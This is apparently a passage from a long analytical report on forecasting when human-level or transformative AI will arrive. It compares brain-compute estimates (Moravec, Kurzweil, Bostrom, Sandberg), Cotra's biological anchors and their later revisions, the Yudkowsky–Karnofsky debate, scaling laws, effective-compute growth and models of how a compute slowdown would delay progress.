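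The better measure depends on the kind of program that produces intelligence. Today's AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying blocks of numbers, so the chip figure is more relevant. By that measure, Moravec's hardware date was about right.

### How the brain estimate moves the date

Other forecasters got higher figures by counting the connections between neurons. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalls that in 2001 Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection.

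In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used two estimates of the brain's computing power. He took the lower, 10¹⁴ operations a second, from Moravec. He reached the higher, 10¹⁷, by assuming 5,000 connections per neuron and about 100 signals a second, each carrying several bits. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to copy a particular brain in software. Their answer depends on how much detail the copy needs: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons, 10¹⁸ for a model of each neuron's signals, and 10²² for a model of the electrical activity inside each neuron. Simulating every molecule would take 10⁴³, more than Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter. These figures are not directly comparable with Moravec's, because a copy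 of a brain may need much more computing than a machine that is merely as capable.

The next table shows how long it would take, from the end of 2025, for $1,000 of AI chips to reach each speed. It treats every kind of operation as equal to one 16-bit operation.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Wait at 60% a year | Wait at 32% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, and Bostrom's lower figure | 10¹⁴ | 3 months | 6 months |
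| Sandberg and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 5 years | 9 years |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 12 years | 20 years |
| Bostrom's higher figure | 10¹⁷ | 15 years | 25 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, signals of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 20 years | 34 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, activity inside neurons | 10²² | 39 years | 67 years |

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 of computing would match a human brain by 2023. At the end of 2025, $1,000 of AI chips was still about 230 times too slow. His estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, but he expected cheap computers to match it in the same decade Moravec did because he assumed much faster growth. He also predicted that a $1,000 computer would have ten billion times the power of a brain by 2049, which implies growth of 142 percent a year from 2023.

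### Whether ability follows hardware

Moravec argued that AI had improved at the same pace as its researchers' computers. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter needed about 10,000 MIPS, though researchers in the 1990s did it by running a 10-MIPS machine for an hour.

Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines as their funding shrank, so they still had only about 1 MIPS each. Between 1990 and 1998 their computing power rose to 500 MIPS, and programs began to recognise speech and read printed text reliably. The timing fits his explanation, although better methods also contributed. He noted that the newer programs learned from examples, whereas programmers had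 written the older ones by hand.

An earlier forecast of Moravec's shows that hardware alone is not enough. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, by about 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator was already faster than that in 2002, at about 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, but in 2010 no computer came close to human ability across a broad range of tasks.

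The fastest supercomputer in the Top500 ranking passed Bostrom's lower target, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, in 2005 and his higher target, 10¹⁷, in 2018. Both dates fall within the ranges he had calculated, but again neither machine led to human-level AI.

Moravec foresaw that training would be separate from use, but he greatly underestimated the computation it would take. He expected large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, to do the training and then copy the results into every robot. At 1,000 times his brain estimate, such a computer would do 10¹⁷ operations a second. It would need about 160 years to match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used to train Grok 4.

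### From running a brain to training one

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI". In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she defined this as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

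No one knew how much training this would take, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists her median for each, assuming the training methods of 2020, and the weight she gave it:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a person does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
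| Neural network, short horizon | AI needs seconds or minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | AI has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | AI needs up to about 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | AI needs up to about 32 years per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

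She reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six anchors were too low.

The three neural network anchors, which together have most of the weight, assume a model that does about as much computation as a brain while it handles the same amount of information. Cotra measured its experience in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. The cost of training is then

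FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per lesson × number of lessons

The middle term is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence gets feedback after one sentence, while one that learns to run companies might have to wait years. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and called the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

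For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm. For the lifetime anchor, she raised the biological figure because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The unadjusted figure also implied a substantial chance that the computing used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, would be enough for transformative AI.

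Cotra then estimated when developers could afford each amount. She assumed that:

- the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, equivalent to growth in performance per dollar of 32 percent a year, until it had fallen a millionfold;
- better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years;
- after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.

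Together these multiply what a developer can achieve by about 2.3 to 2.6 each year. At 2.5-fold a year, it takes about 33 years to cross the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors, compared with 64 years at 60 percent growth. Progress slows once the cap on spending takes effect.

Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Biological Anchors*. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision. When announcing the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that her estimates were "very much in flux".

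Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, soon revised these forecasts to a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). One reason was that she now thought AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could quickly develop the other abilities needed. She also thought shorter horizons might be enough to train it, and some abilities had improved faster than forecasters expected.

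### The growth rate Cotra got wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compares Cotra's growth rates with later measurements by Epoch AI. Effective compute counts both extra computing and better algorithms. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

They were close on spending and the price of computing. Their largest error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year instead of the 30 percent they had assumed. That error accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured in logarithms. Much of the rest came from longer training runs, which they had left out. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

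Cotra had taken her algorithm estimate mainly from one study of image recognition. It found that by 2019 a program needed 44 times less training compute to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that the study had instead understated progress, because AlexNet's level had become easy to reach and progress is faster on harder tasks. Even the study's own rate, about 68 percent a year, would have been far too low.

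Cotra had also written that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any of the model's other three main components. Her model used a single value for the rate at which algorithms improve instead of a range, so its output understated how uncertain the date was. It put the probability of transformative AI by 2030 at less than 10 percent.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) argued that Cotra had erred in the opposite direction, because the price of computing would fall more slowly than she assumed. So far it has fallen faster. Performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, compared with the 32 percent she assumed.

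When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten observed that the new date matches current opinion. This agreement is weak evidence for the anchors, because that opinion is also a forecast and much of it relies on the same growth rates.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky argued that nobody can use biology to predict when human-level AI will arrive, however careful their estimates. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first of these.

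The brain is a single example of how much computing evolution needed, and machines may use computing in a completely different way. Yudkowsky drew an analogy with energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

Yudkowsky was confident that a well-designed machine could match a mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do many things at once. A fast processor can imitate this parallel work by doing the steps one after another, and it can also speed up calculations in which each step depends on the last, which slow parallel parts cannot do. If he is right, a date for human-level AI based on the brain's operation count would be too late, provided that researchers find a good enough design.

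Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's method was meant to set a rough upper bound on when human-level AI would arrive. Once developers can afford to train AI by brute force, someone will probably do so or find a cheaper way. An unexpected breakthrough would make AI arrive earlier, which is consistent with an upper bound.

Karnofsky also rejected the energy comparison. AI had steadily improved as it used more computing, and it had begun to manage tasks such as vision and speech as its computing power came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. If energy use had shown the same pattern, he would have taken a forecast based on energy seriously too.

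Karnofsky's reply works only if brute force would eventually succeed. Yudkowsky doubted this, and expected a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design to stop improving at about the level of GPT-4. Later models went far beyond GPT-4, which counts against him, although developers also changed how they trained and used them. The largest change, in about 2024, was to let models compute much more before answering. Astral Codex Ten judged this too small to count as the new approach Yudkowsky had expected.

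Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about the record of such forecasts. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that people always predict that human-level AI is about thirty years away, and noted that a 2020 report with a median forecast of 2050 fits it exactly. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts follow the rule only loosely. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast was impressive for its time, because most people then considered human-level AI too remote to think about.

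Yudkowsky's energy argument shows that the total amount of a resource proves little unless we know how that resource relates to ability. The argument does not rule out such a relationship for computing, and the evidence for one has become much stronger since 2021. But that evidence comes from experiments on AI models and does not depend on estimates of the brain's computing power.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) raised the broader objection that people who expect AI to transform society disagree with sceptics mainly about history and philosophy rather than technical facts. The disputed questions are whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stall. Fisher and Severini argued that science cannot prove an answer to any of them.

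Fisher and Severini's main examples include Kurzweil and Bostrom. The premise that ability follows from hardware does depend on the view that enough computation of the right kind produces intelligence. But Fisher and Severini underestimate how much of these forecasts people can check, including the price of a chip and whether a model succeeds at a task.

They made the same criticism of sceptics who expect growth to level off. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and predicted that it would settle at about 72 percent of the population. Internet use has since reached about 92 percent.

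Fisher and Severini warned that belief in the forecasts can help make them come true, because companies and governments that expect powerful AI race to build it. If a predicted date then proved accurate, that would be partly because the forecast had attracted money.

### The forecasts in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

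Three days before the proof's release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) how six recent models had done on tasks drawn from its own work. No model did any of the tasks to the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. When Epoch AI graded the results by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. It found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

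Moravec had expected such unevenness. He compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power would slowly flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. In 1998 he thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within half a century, by about 2048. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis fits this order, and the date he predicted for the peaks is still more than twenty years away.

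Theorem proving did not require a computer as fast as the brain. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had tried to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. The run took about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, equivalent to a second and a half of brain activity by Moravec's estimate. But EQP was narrow, and a faster computer would not have enabled it to write a report.

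Cotra's definition of transformative AI uses a different test, which is whether the world economy grows ten times as fast. That would mean growth of about 32 percent a year, and the actual rate is around 3 percent. Her original forecast of a 10 percent chance by 2031 has therefore not yet been proved wrong, although one of its main inputs was wrong.

A forecaster can also get the date right for the wrong reason. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. If it arrives then, his date will be correct, but the hardware calculation behind it will have failed. Assuming 60 percent growth a year from the end of 2025, $1,000 of AI chips will still be about 35 times slower than his estimate of the brain. Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050 partly because he thought researchers would find a new approach. If they reach it that soon by scaling up the present one, he too will have been right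 about the timing but wrong about that reason.

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on schedule, but the strongest AI models came from companies that trained them in data centres costing billions of dollars, not from people experimenting with cheap machines at home.

The brain estimates also vary too widely for the arrival date of human-level AI to confirm the method. They run from 10¹² operations a second, if Moravec's figure is scaled by number of neurons, to 10¹⁸ for a model of every neuron's signals. At 60 percent growth a year, $1,000 of AI chips reaches the low estimate in about 2016 and the high one in about 2045. Human-level AI in almost any year in that period would fit one of the estimates.

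## Predicting ability from the compute used in training

Forecasters can predict AI ability without estimating the brain's computing power, by measuring how ability has risen with training compute and then extrapolating the growth of compute. In many fields, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of ability, so progress should slow when compute grows more slowly. If training compute grew 1.6-fold a year instead of the current 5-fold, it would take 3.4 years to grow as much as it now does in one.

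Growth in ability would slow by less than that if developers kept improving their algorithms at the present rate. Researchers disagree about whether developers could do so, because finding and testing better algorithms also takes compute.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas for how a language model's errors fall as its developer uses more training compute. Researchers call them scaling laws. The usual form is a power law:

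L = L₀ + kC^(−α)

C is training compute, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find k and α by fitting the curve to models of different sizes.

The exponent α is small, so developers must keep multiplying compute to make steady gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 in small experiments. At that value, halving the removable part of the loss takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of 0.154, which lowers the multiple to about 90. If compute grows fivefold a year, halving that part of the loss would take 4.6 years with the smaller exponent and 2.8 with the larger. At 60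 percent a year, it would take 16 and 10 years respectively.

Scaling laws can mislead when researchers extend them too far. Kaplan advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models rather than more data. Hoffmann found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later research traced Kaplan's error partly to the small models in his experiments.

Forecasters also compare training compute directly with performance on tasks, because no formula predicts from a model's loss whether it can, for example, write a legal brief.

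### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, made this comparison in five fields. They collected records of performance and computing power, some going back to the 1950s, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power explains | Yearly growth in computing power |
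|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Temperature forecasts | error smaller by about 0.3°F | 73–94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

Elo ratings are based on players' results, and a player rated 242 points above an opponent scores about 80 percent of the points in a match. Extra computing power would add about 49 Elo points a year to a chess program's rating if computing power grew 60 percent annually, but only 10 if it grew 10 percent.

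Thompson and colleagues attributed 49 to 94 percent of the improvement to computing power, which is probably too much. Algorithms improved over the same decades, and a regression on computing power alone also counts their effect whenever the two rose together. Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that their figures include the new algorithms needed to use the extra power. In chess, better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed. According to one study they cite, a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 processor would have played at Kasparov's level, while Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors to do so.

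They had better evidence that more computing power helps at all. Before the US weather agency buys a faster computer, for example, its scientists can let the current one run twice as long and check whether the forecast improves.

The data are also thin in places. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing power. The oil result covers only BP, because three other companies lacked reliable data. It also leaves out a decline of 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out. The Go result rests on 104 observations and the chess result on only 31, but the chess figure is close to the 200 points that Deep Blue's designers had expected from a tenfold increase in speed.

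### Effective compute

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If a new method reaches a given ability with a third of the compute older methods needed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

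They also considered what would happen if investment stopped growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still divide the cost of a fixed AI task by at least four each year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This forecast is safer than one about new abilities because it doesn't depend on knowing what a model with ten billion times the effective compute could do.

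The factor for algorithms is by far the least certain. Gundlach and colleagues could account for gains of about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Compounded over three years, the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 16,000.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate even higher, at 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It measures how quickly developers cut the compute needed to match an ability that some model already had. Matching a model can be much easier than surpassing it, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier language model with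 3 percent of its training compute. This method requires an existing larger model, so it cannot produce the next leading model in the same way.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Multiplying the three factors assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, a leading design before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run.

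They extended this pattern to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used to train a notable model in 2023, and calculated that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the gain came from the transformer and from Hoffmann's rule for balancing model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold.

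Algorithms can appear to improve rapidly when nobody is inventing new ones, depending on the baseline used for comparison. If a developer keeps the same transformer design and trains larger versions of it each year, its efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but does not rise at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

The experiments were small, with the LSTM runs all below 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 figure therefore extrapolates the pattern by about five orders of magnitude, and Kaplan's error shows how risky such extrapolation is. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test the effect of better training data, which Epoch AI suspects has produced most of the recent gains.

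Developers need compute to discover algorithms as well as to benefit from them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson) reported that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments.

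Cunningham and colleagues also gave a reason to expect less dependence on compute in future. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

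In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated how much a compute slowdown would delay AI if algorithms depended entirely on compute. Like METR, they measured ability by the length of software task that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

Let Y be this task length, C training compute, E the compute for experiments and A the efficiency of algorithms. The model has two equations:

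Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

In the first, task length depends on effective compute, AC. In the second, more experiments speed up the improvement of algorithms, while β makes each further improvement harder as algorithms get better. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which requires

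growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Suppose training and experimental compute both grow at a continuous rate g, and each 1 percent rise in effective compute lengthens tasks by s percent. Then

growth of Y = s(1 + λ/β)g

Task length therefore grows in proportion to compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, tasks take twice as long to double in length.

To check that s is roughly constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic chart, task length rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with s about 0.45. Ten times the training compute multiplied task length by 2.8. If λ/β is 0.95, as estimated for OpenAI, ten times the compute for both training and experiments would eventually multiply task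 length by 7.7.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that the computing a dollar buys will keep growing at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 will stay at its 2029–2030 level. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028, and models reach one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

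Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. Suppose growth continues at its present pace for three years, then slows so that what is now a year's progress takes 3.4 years. A milestone that would have taken four years then takes 6.4, and one that would have taken six takes about 13.

### Objections to the forecast

The forecast assumes that only compute limits research on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers, whose number keeps growing when growth in compute slows, but the result changed little. Halving the growth in compute slowed growth in task length by about 45 percent instead of 50.

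AI systems that do research could change more. The model assumes they don't speed up progress without extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that for this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale of general ability, would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent, based on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported getting four times as much done with AI. They thought the survey answers were very likely too high, but expected the effect to grow as models improve.

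Tests of AI research agents also suggest that compute still matters. When METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Such agents could soften the effect of slower compute growth, but the tests give little reason to think they could already make up for it.

Another objection is that Whitfill and colleagues assumed task length and compute had both grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40 percent acceleration in METR's task lengths starting in October 2024. If this faster pace reflects a lasting change in what developers get from each unit of compute, the forecast is too pessimistic because it relies on an average over the whole period.

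The forecast could also be too optimistic. Among the Llama and Qwen models, the gains levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for such diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. They suggested that the gains may have levelled off because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of data. Correcting for this reduced the levelling off but did not eliminate it.

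Events have not yet tested the central prediction, because the slower path stays close to the old trend until about 2028.

### If growth fell from 5-fold to 1.6-fold a year

Once AI budgets stop outgrowing the economy, training compute might grow by about 60 percent a year. One year of growth at the present rate would then take

ln 5 / ln 1.6 = 1.609 / 0.470 = 3.4 years

The effect on effective compute depends on what happens to algorithms:

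| Algorithms after the slowdown | Effective compute now, growth per year | After the slowdown | Time to match one year of present growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still improve 10-fold a year | 50-fold | 16-fold | 1.4 years |
| Still improve 3-fold a year | 15-fold | 4.8-fold | 1.7 years |
| Slow from 3-fold a year in proportion to compute | 15-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.4 years |

Progress would therefore slow to between 29 and 71 percent of its present pace. A slowdown in compute growth matters less the faster algorithms are improving now, provided that they can keep improving without that growth. If ability shows diminishing returns to effective compute, even the longest of these times could be too short.

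The results of Gundlach and colleagues favour the bottom row, as does the nearly straight line within the Llama and Qwen families. Recent progress in AI is harder to reconcile with that row.

### What reasoning models changed

The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since then. Among other models, the best score rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

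Training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout, but progress came at two very different rates. Extending the earlier relationship between compute and the index would have predicted less than half of the index's later rise.

The new models still depended on compute, but developers used more of it for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards those that work, and for letting models calculate longer before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used for initial training, although the models cost more to run.

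The acceleration may also cover a narrower range of abilities than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics tests. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning tasks and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

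Epoch AI observed that abilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. The best ECI score rose from 142.7 to 156.2 over that year, close to the usual yearly rise of 14 points. This is a rough test, but it counts strongly against predicting ability from the size of the largest training run alone.

A smaller final training run counts less against predicting ability from all the compute a developer has. OpenAI's data centres used about 9.5 times as much electrical power at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, so the company had far more compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and running models. The effect of a slowdown in training compute therefore depends on its cause. If developers choose smaller final runs because other uses of compute bring larger gains, progress may continue without slowing. A shortage of money, chips or electricity would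 reduce every use at once, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

The ECI allows a rough estimate of how much such a shortage would slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the index rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute would then account for 10.5 of the 14 points the index now gains each year, while 1.6-fold growth would add only 3.1. The index would rise by 6.6 points a year if the other 3.5 points continued unchanged, or by 4.1 if all progress slowed in the same proportion as the contribution from compute.

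The estimate of 15 points is probably too high. It comes from comparing many models, and the ones trained with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms. It also implies that fivefold annual growth in compute should by itself have raised the scores of the older, non-reasoning models by 10.5 points a year, but they rose by only 6.

Meta's three Llama 3.1 models allow a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in size. The largest used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest and scored 13.6 points higher, a gain of 8 points for each tenfold increase. Most of the gain came between the small and medium models, and the smallest model's score is uncertain by several points either way. At 8 points per tenfold increase, slowing compute growth to 1.6-fold a year would reduce the index's annual rise by only about 4 points, to 10, if everything else continued as before.
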